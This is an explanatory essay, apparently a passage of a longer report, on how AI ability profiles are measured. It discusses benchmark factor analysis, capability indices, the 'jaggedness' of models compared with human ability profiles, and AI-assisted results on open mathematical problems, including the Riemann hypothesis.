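Hou and colleagues also tested whether the abilities psychologists distinguish are useful for describing models. They grouped the tasks under working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning, and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). If these groups reflected real abilities in the models, a model's scores on the other tasks in a group should help predict its score on a new one better than its general level alone does. The improvement was about 3% and could have been due to chance, since about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. The models may still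 have distinct abilities, but the results from this battery give little reason to think that they match the human ones.

A large first component doesn't have to measure ability. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires of the kind psychologists use to measure people's traits. The first component accounted for 47% of the variance, and it partly reflected how readily a model agreed with statements about having feelings and bodily experiences. Most such statements have no right answer, unlike benchmark questions, so the result doesn't undermine the positive manifold. But it shows that a large first component is weak evidence for anything until researchers find out what it measures.

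### What the explanations of human *g* predict

The four explanations of the human factor each have a counterpart in models, and the counterparts make different predictions.

If there is a common cause, the obvious candidate is the amount of computation used in training. If computation is the cause, models trained with equal amounts of it should show no correlation between benchmarks. Kearns still found correlations of 0.48 after controlling for size, which suggests that size isn't the whole cause. But size is a crude measure of computation, since a small model can train for a long time on good data.

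In a language model, Thomson's bonds would be the many small things that the model may or may not have learned. In his theory, two tests that each use 73% of the bonds correlate at 0.73, which is the average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's study. That share seems high but plausible, because nearly every benchmark requires a model to read English, follow instructions and give its answer in the right format. Tests with less in common should correlate less. The weaker factor in Hou's more varied battery and the low correlation for image puzzles both fit this prediction, though neither is strong evidence.

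Under mutualism, a model that gets better at programming would learn logic or mathematics more easily. The correlations between abilities should be weak early in training and grow as improvement in one ability aids the others. Researchers can test this far more directly in models than in children. They could train two copies of the same network, give only one of them extra programming material, and see whether it also improves at subjects the material doesn't cover.

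Process overlap theory predicts that a few general processes, such as keeping track of instructions, hold weak models back on every kind of task. The general factor should therefore be strongest among weak models and decline as these failures become rare. The decline Krakauer found fits this prediction, but the evidence is weak because it comes from so few models. Coaching that covered all subjects at first and only some later would produce the same pattern.

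Epoch AI reduces the question to two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve each one. The "deep" world corresponds to a common cause, but none of the four theories of human *g* closely matches the "contingent" one. The nearest human comparison might be a child whose wealthy family pays for lessons in every subject. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, so more factor analyses of the same kind of data won't distinguish them. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on. Haznitrama's 0.86 is some evidence for the "deep" world, if the adapted tests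 really were unfamiliar.

### Capability indices

Whatever causes the dominant dimension, researchers can use it to compare models that never took the same tests. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines the scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that it can follow progress for longer than any single benchmark remains useful. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. In simplified form, the expected score is

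1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. An earlier model that scored 27% on the old benchmark must have a capability of about 120, so we can place it about 20 points below the first model even if nobody ever ran it on the new benchmark. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores.

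The index assumes that one number is enough, which Epoch AI justifies by the agreement between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* nonetheless accepts that a single number can't fully describe a model, because one model may be better at programming and another at interpreting images.

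Different indices tend to agree, but this is weak evidence that they measure the right thing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds its own capability scale, which correlates at 0.93 with Epoch AI's across 504 models and at 0.88 with release date across 757 models. The paper concedes that almost any competent measure would pass these checks.

Studies that look beyond the first dimension disagree about what is left:

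- In Epoch AI's own data the first component accounted for only about half of the variance, and a second was of borderline significance. Models with high scores on the second were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".
- *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks and finds that two dimensions predict missing scores best. The second separates benchmarks by subject and does not rank models by how capable they are.
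- *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares 14 models on 950 measures. One component accounts for 80% of the variance, and the rest is too large to be measurement error but is scattered over many small components.
- *The Price of Intelligence* could not look for further factors, because too few models had taken the same benchmarks.

The second dimension seems to depend on which benchmarks and developers the table includes. If there were one important second ability, these studies should have found similar second dimensions. Claudiness, for example, may reflect Anthropic's business decision to concentrate on programming and computer tasks, which at the time did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the "contingent" world.

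The variance that the first dimension leaves unexplained can still matter in practice. Suppose the first dimension accounts for 80% of the variance on a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Two models with the same score on that dimension would still differ on the benchmark by about 10 points on average, though some of that difference would be measurement error.

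## How the ability profiles of AI systems differ from human ones

Factor analysis shows how models differ from one another, so it misses any strength or weakness they all share. To find those, researchers have to compare models with people. They usually find that a model is much better than people at some things and much worse at others, a pattern they call jagged.

### Where the word comes from

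Researchers noticed that AI systems have uneven abilities before the term "jaggedness" came into use. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers needed little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for basic perception.

The use of "jagged" to describe AI abilities dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to the model completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it. On another task, which the researchers chose because the model handled it badly, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The tasks themselves didn't make it obvious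 which ones suited the model. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

In a July 2024 post, *Jagged Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but might say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, play senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, or miscount the letter *r* in "barrier". *Phrase*, a post on a linguistics mailing list, suggests that the 2023 study probably inspired him.

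The model used by the consultants in Dell'Acqua's study could do only one of two tasks of similar difficulty. The same is true of most human specialists. The models Karpathy described failed at tasks much easier than others they could do. This is rarer in people, and it is what Hernández-Orallo calls low generality, at least when difficulty is measured on a human scale.

### An IQ test for chatbots

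The most direct way to compare AI systems with people is to give them a test that has human norms. For *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues adapted 11 subtests from the previous edition of the Wechsler battery for adults and gave them to six models from 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 in verbal comprehension, 145 in working memory and 81 in perceptual reasoning, which covers tasks such as completing visual patterns. GPT-4o scored 141, 150 and 58 on the same measures. If the three scores correlated at 0.5 in people, a typical adult's highest and lowest scores would be about 18 points apart, compared with 64 for Claude and 92 for GPT-4o.

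The working-memory scores probably overstate the models' ability, because a person has to remember the digits in a test while a model still has them in its input when it answers. Hou and colleagues gave digit tests to their 54 openly available models. The models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. A person who could hold nine digits in mind would find it easy to reverse three, so the same test seems to measure different abilities in people and models.

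Because the models scored near the top or bottom on so many subtests, Galatzer-Levy's team built a harder battery of nine tests and gave it to six Gemini models released over several generations. Two of the tests used the same algebra to work out which shapes will balance a scale, one in words and the other in pictures.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
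| Vocabulary | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Algebra in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Algebra in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing patterns | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report a gap of about 20 points between words and pictures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores for spotting what is missing improved more slowly, but still rose from 53% to 80%. These results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the models have an architectural bias towards language and that their ability to organise what they see has "remained largely stagnant". The new battery has no human norms, so it can show that a model's weak points are improving but not how they compare with a person's.

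### "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a wider range of human abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They turn this into a checklist of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, each worth 10% of the total. McGrew, a co-author, has spent decades working on that model.

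| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

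GPT-4 scored zero in four areas, partly because it could neither see nor hear. GPT-5 scored zero in only one, storing new long-term memories. A person can remember today what someone told them yesterday, but GPT-5 began each conversation with no record of earlier ones. GPT-5 also scored zero on some narrower abilities that the table doesn't show, including avoiding made-up facts (4% of the total score) and visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube (2%). The three kinds of memory accounted for 22 of the 43 points it lacked.

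Developers often use a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. These methods work up to a point, as a notebook does for someone with a poor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on tasks that build up weeks of context.

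The checklist shows a model's weaknesses much better than its strengths. Each ability counts for at most 10%, so GPT-5 gets the same score for mathematics as a highly proficient adult, however much better it is. The human standard is also an ideal. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score a sample of people, and they say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which few educated adults have. Graders also have to judge many of the tasks by hand, so two graders could reach different totals.

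The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so Hendrycks and colleagues seem not to have scored any later models. *Coherence based measure of AGI*, by other researchers, reworks the original figures to penalise imbalance between abilities and puts GPT-5 at about 24%.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would supply the human sample that the checklist lacks. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

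In the evaluation, testers first give the system a variety of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. Unlike Hendrycks's checklist, this method shows strengths as well as weaknesses, at least until the system beats everyone in the sample.

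The framework treats a score below the human median on any faculty as a sign of "significant cognitive weakness". If people's scores on the ten faculties all correlated at 0.5, most people would fail this test, since only one in eleven would score above the median on all ten. A system could therefore fail it and still have a profile as even as most people's. The framework describes the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as matching almost anyone, but at the same correlation only about one person in 100,000 would reach that level.

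The framework is still a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. According to the framework, good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced a public contest to design tests for five of the abilities.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with three groups of people on 15 abilities related to awareness of oneself, other people and one's situation. The best model beat the human average overall, but most models were well below people in metacognition and self-awareness. Hou's smaller models also had poor metacognition. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from the same person, the person had been more confident in the right one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. For the models, the figure was 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

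In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems with nearly 20,000 questions from existing benchmarks. The systems were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, using things as means to an end, and keeping track of objects out of sight. Their profiles were similar to one another, a shared pattern of the kind that factor analysis misses. But the researchers rated each question's demands separately for each ability, and warn that a high demand on one ability isn't equivalent to a high demand on another. These results alone therefore don't show whether the profiles are more uneven than a person's.

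### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a single number for how uneven a profile is. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which gives a standard score, *z*. They cut off extreme values at a limit such as 3 or −3, so that one superhuman ability doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the results:

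*J* = √(Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average *z* score. A model equally far above people on every task has an index of zero, as does one equally far below them.

The example uses AIME 2025, a 15-question school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

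| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| *z* in mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| *z* in visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so its index fell to 0.91.

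The jaggedness index can also be calculated for people. If scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.5 across people, about 0.25% of people would have a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and 7% would have one as large as that of the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks can only illustrate the method, but the example shows how much the index depends on the choice of people and tests. The mathematics baseline comes from students who qualified for the competition, while the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary adults. Measured against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the cut-off of 3, which would raise its index to about 2.0.

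Tests also have maximum scores. A model that answered everything correctly would have a *z* of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so its index would be 0.47. That jaggedness would come entirely from how people's scores are spread. The index would stay at 0.47 even if the model improved at harder mathematics.

### Ahead and behind in late 2026

Chollet's puzzles were for years the standard example of something easy for people and hard for AI. They no longer are. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, lists scores on all three versions in *Results*:

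| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
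| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. When the test was new, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, as ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Six months after the test's release, GPT-6 had an almost perfect score.

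GPT-6 also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public by counting the actions each player needed. On 96% of levels, the model used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

GPT-6's near-perfect score of 99.9% depended on being able to keep its hidden reasoning, as well as its notes, from one request to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. Letting it keep its reasoning arguably makes for a fairer comparison with people, who remember their earlier thoughts during a game without having to write them down. Earlier models were presumably tested only with notes, so in comparable conditions the score probably rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7%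 for GPT-6, which is still a very large increase.

ARC Prize doesn't take these results as proof of general intelligence. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of life. The results also apply only to the strongest models. Inkling 2 Small is close to the leaders on the original puzzles but can do almost nothing on the games.

The strongest models are ahead of most people in factual knowledge, competition mathematics, reading and writing speed, and now in working out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle. The evidence on their weaknesses is older. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (April 2026) found that robots still struggled in unstructured environments, with the notable exception of self-driving cars. The software company TinyFish (2026), summarising the same report, says that one leading model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about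 90% for people. Lasting memory, metacognition and some kinds of tracking and counting were also weak when researchers last measured them, but several of those measurements used models that are now at least a year old.

Lists of human advantages over AI go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) includes ARC-AGI-2 in its list and gives the best AI score as 4.9%, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 89.2% in June.

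### Are the profiles levelling out?

The Gemini results and the ARC scores suggest that the leading models' abilities are becoming more even. A.I. developers have closed some of the widest gaps of 2024, including visual patterns, within about two years. TinyFish concluded from the AI Index in April that the unevenness was not obviously shrinking, but that was before GPT-6.

The scores in "A Definition of AGI" became more uneven between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with the standard deviation across the ten abilities rising from 2.7 to 3.1 points. GPT-4's profile was fairly even because it was weak at most things. GPT-5 reached the maximum in two abilities, while its memory storage score stayed at zero. A model can improve at nearly everything and still become more uneven if one ability doesn't improve.

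The choice of benchmarks also distorts the trend, in two directions. Researchers design new benchmarks around whatever current models can't do, as ARC Prize did when ARC-AGI-2 was nearly saturated, so a list of recent benchmarks will always contain some very low scores. But a well-known benchmark gives developers a reason to fix the weakness it measures, so weaknesses that nobody measures may last longer. The safest conclusion is that the leading models have become more even on the abilities researchers have tested repeatedly, and that lasting memory is the most important one still in doubt.

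Morris and colleagues expect AI abilities to remain jagged but concede that this may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might be able to find its own weaknesses and train itself to overcome them.

### The human yardstick

Jaggedness is defined by comparison with people, so it may reflect the human ability profile as much as the AI's. Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". A model whose strengths and weaknesses matched the human pattern would count as perfectly smooth, even if that pattern were very uneven by some other standard.

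If Hou's models were the baseline, people's abilities would look jagged, because people can reverse three digits almost every time but usually fail to repeat nine. Moravec made the similar observation that recognising a face seems easier than long division only because evolution has equipped us so well for it.

This is a good reason not to treat every difference from people as a defect, but a weaker reason to stop measuring AI systems against people, because people designed most jobs, tools and exams for other people. Someone who sees a colleague solve a hard problem can usually trust them with an easy one of the same kind. The consultants in Dell'Acqua's study got worse results by trusting a model when they shouldn't have, and a profile comparing the model's abilities with human performance could have helped them avoid this.

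Some unevenness in AI abilities doesn't depend on comparison with humans. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% of the algebra problems when they were presented in words but only 69% when the same equations were presented as pictures. The mathematics was identical, so the model was failing to apply skills it already had.

### Patchy experts

Another objection is that people's abilities are just as uneven. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master could correctly place far more pieces than a beginner if the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage if the pieces were arranged randomly. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed a basic rule of bridge and found that experts' play suffered more than novices'.

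Ordinary human skills can be as brittle as those of AI systems. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher and colleagues posed as customers and bought fruit and snacks from five Brazilian children who worked as street vendors. The children worked out 98% of the prices correctly. When the researchers later gave them the same kind of arithmetic as written sums, they got 37% right. A child who can price ten coconuts but can't multiply 35 by 10 on paper is similar to a model that solves equations but ranks 9.11 above 9.9.

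These studies show that we shouldn't compare a model with an imaginary person who does everything equally well. Averaging many people's scores hides how uneven each person's abilities are. If abilities correlate at 0.5, a typical person's jaggedness index over many tasks would be about 0.7, not zero.

People's abilities are uneven mostly in specialised skills. As Prunty and colleagues point out, employers can assume that nearly all adults share basic abilities such as perceiving their surroundings and communicating. An accountant who knows nothing about chess can still remember a meeting from that morning, and could learn the rules of chess by the evening. GPT-5 had expert knowledge in many fields but couldn't remember a meeting from earlier the same day. The 64-point gap in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IQ scores was also far beyond the normal human range. So people's expertise is about as uneven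 as AI's, but the models of 2024 and 2025 were much more uneven than people in basic abilities. It is less certain that the best models still are.

### Why the profiles are uneven

Researchers have suggested several causes for these differences, including gaps in the training data. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that text and images record what people do but reveal little about some of the mental processes behind it. A published proof, for example, doesn't usually show how the mathematician noticed a mistake or decided to give up on an approach. A model trained on such material will be unreliable at whatever the material lacks. This would explain why models are weak at metacognition, and if it is right, training on recordings of people's thought processes should help.

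Other gaps come from how models work. Most language models receive text as tokens, so they don't process individual letters directly. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's trouble with parts of words to this, a problem GPT-5 largely overcame. Long-term memory is limited because a model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it can store what it learns later only in notes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting the settings as the model gains experience.

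Galatzer-Levy and colleagues speculate that the models were poor at visual tasks because they lacked an integrated picture of the world or had too little visual training data. The later Gemini scores make a permanent limit on visual reasoning unlikely, though they don't show what changed.

Training on tasks with checkable answers may be another cause. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a number with the right answer or run a piece of code, but no program can reliably assess whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Models should therefore improve fastest where answers are easy to check, and Morris and colleagues suggest that this training may increase jaggedness.

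The rapid progress on Chollet's puzzles fits this explanation, since each puzzle has one right answer. But checkability can't be the full explanation. It is easy to check whether a model remembers an address from yesterday, yet GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Developers also have commercial reasons to concentrate on programming, which would produce a similar profile even if every skill were equally easy to check.

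Some of the jaggedness people notice in AI abilities comes from comparing different products. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Karpathy distinguishes people who have tried only a free chatbot or its voice mode from those who use the latest models with good supporting software. The first group sees silly mistakes and the second sees hours of programming work done well, but the two groups are often using different models.

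Developers could test the effect of training on checkable tasks by calculating the jaggedness index before and after that stage, using enough tasks for the index to be meaningful. Morris and colleagues recommend such measurements at several stages of development but leave them to future research.

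## Whether AI's breadth comes with original insight

The best AI systems now beat most people at competition mathematics, but competition problems, like insight puzzles, are a poor test of originality because their answers are already known. Open research problems are a better test because a model can't have memorised the solution. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of them, including the most famous one. These results show how hard a problem AI systems can solve, but not whether they used a new idea to solve it.

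### Tao on breadth and depth

In the March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth", or at least human experts do.

Much of his evidence came from about 1,100 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about 50 of them, and then progress had slowed. Hardly anyone had worked on most of the 50 before, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. In systematic tests, AI tools solved only 1 or 2% of the problems they tried, but they could try so many that the list of successes looked impressive.

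Tao thought AI tools would find deeper problems harder. In his experience, existing methods can usually solve about 80% of the problem in a top journal paper, and the authors have to invent something for the rest. AI tools were already good at trying the standard methods, but he hadn't seen them invent what was missing. They were also bad at building on partial progress. He compared them to robots that can jump two metres, higher than any person, but can't grab a handhold partway up a cliff and jump again from there.

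Tao's "breadth" is close to coverage, though it also includes the number of problems a system can attempt. His "depth" combines the two kinds of peak capability, solving very hard problems and having new ideas.

In the same interview he compared the arrival of AI to the Copernican revolution, because people used to put human intelligence at the centre of the universe and are now discovering other kinds with different strengths and weaknesses. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that a model may answer a complex question more accurately than experts and also assert that all odd numbers are prime, a mistake that human mathematicians unlearn very early. If they are right, a machine might solve a problem without the deep insight a person would need. It might also produce a new idea that mathematicians are slow to recognise.

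### What happened next

Tao was right about breadth. He had told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve a few high-profile ones. On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). That success rate of about 9% is well above Tao's 1 or 2%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the problems were different and OpenAI didn't say which ones its agents failed to solve.

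He was wrong about how soon AI would solve the hardest problems. In October he said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. As thezvi notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof came 35 days later from Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, with an error of about 40,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

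*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that, by early December, 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is good evidence that AI systems aren't limited to counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find just by searching. But it doesn't show that their proofs contain new ideas, because a proof can also come from trying known methods until one works.

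### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. A square grid gives surprisingly many such pairs. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point in the middle has 12 others exactly one unit away. Four are five steps away along a row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². With other carefully chosen spacings, a large enough grid gives each point even more such neighbours, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

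In May 2026 GPT-5.4 found a counterexample. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) explains that the model used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in this kind of problem didn't usually use. The new step was to see that these particular methods would help. The methods already existed, and the problem was already connected with number theory, since the grid depends on how many ways a number can be written as a sum of two squares.

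That counts as an insight, though a fairly modest one, because it connects two subjects that he calls adjacent. But most human proofs also apply old ideas in new places, as Yuri Manin observed, and it would be unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard. The mathematician Will Sawin soon found a better proof, so the idea was clear enough for people to build on.

The result doesn't show how GPT-5.4 reached it, just as von Neumann's instant answer to the fly puzzle didn't show how he solved it. The model may have recognised a similarity between the two subjects or tried one method after another.

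### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge, because nobody yet understands all of it. It grew out of an older argument about finite number systems, where counting goes in a circle, as on a clock. Mathematicians proved versions of the hypothesis for these systems decades ago. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary method for some of them, based on the fact that a polynomial of degree 1,000 can be zero at no more than 1,000 points. If it is zero ten times over at each point, as (*x* − 3)¹⁰ is at 3, there can be no more than 100 such points. Stepanov used this to limit how many solutions an equation can have.

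You check that a polynomial vanishes repeatedly by taking its derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative, so nobody knew how to use the method for ordinary primes.

Alpöge's announcement, which thezvi quotes, describes how he and Claude got around this. He was combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided Claude to a similar situation for ordinary primes. Claude suggested replacing repeated vanishing with a long chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift is an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum with *X* terms, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, an idea Alpöge said would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

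The simplified setting is easier to assess because it led to a short new proof of a famous theorem. In 1980 Pierre Deligne published a very general result about finite number systems, and Zhang (2026), in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*, counts three earlier proofs of it. The new one adds up the same terms in two different orders, which in simplified form gives

*qN* = *M*ᵏ + *R*

Here *M* is the sum that must be small according to the theorem, *q* is the size of the number system, *N* is a related sum over the solutions of an equation, and *R* is a remainder that standard methods show to be small. Geometry shows that *N* and *M*ᵏ have opposite signs. If *M*ᵏ is positive, *qN* is negative, so *M*ᵏ can't be larger than the size of *R*, and *M* must be small too.

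Adding terms in a different order is a very old trick, but in more than 40 years nobody had published a proof of Deligne's theorem that used it this way. This use of the trick is therefore the best evidence in this case for an original idea. It is weaker evidence that the idea was Claude's, because Zhang credits the suggestion to Alpöge, who made it in a note on his joint work with Claude, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

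There is strong evidence that the full proof combines known mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and had software assign each step of five proofs to one of them. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the largest share of links between different fields, 29%. Part of the reason may be its length, since a proof with 17 million lines of code has more chances to draw on different fields.

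Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, which won at chess by searching huge numbers of moves. He adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. His map can't confirm this, because a link between two fields counts the same whether it is routine or astonishing. The chess comparison also leaves out the hardest part, which is choosing what to try. There are so many possible arguments that a blind search would never reach a proof this long, so Claude and Alpöge must have been very good at choosing.

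Mathematicians disagree about what the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis has achieved so far. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł's complaint that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. James Maynard thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Both could be right. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, provides a 265-page draft guide, but even this reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

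In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) sets aside the question of what AI can do but explains why new ideas in its proofs are hard to find. AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and the most novel ones only briefly. People writing proofs leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down.

*Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), from a number theorist's blog, likens Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books, and says other people must now learn to read it. Persiflage later accepted a reader's criticism that this made Alpöge sound too passive.

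### Records and new questions

AI can also break a record with an entirely human idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2*x* + 1. Its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, AI-assisted searches between August and November 2026 raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32.

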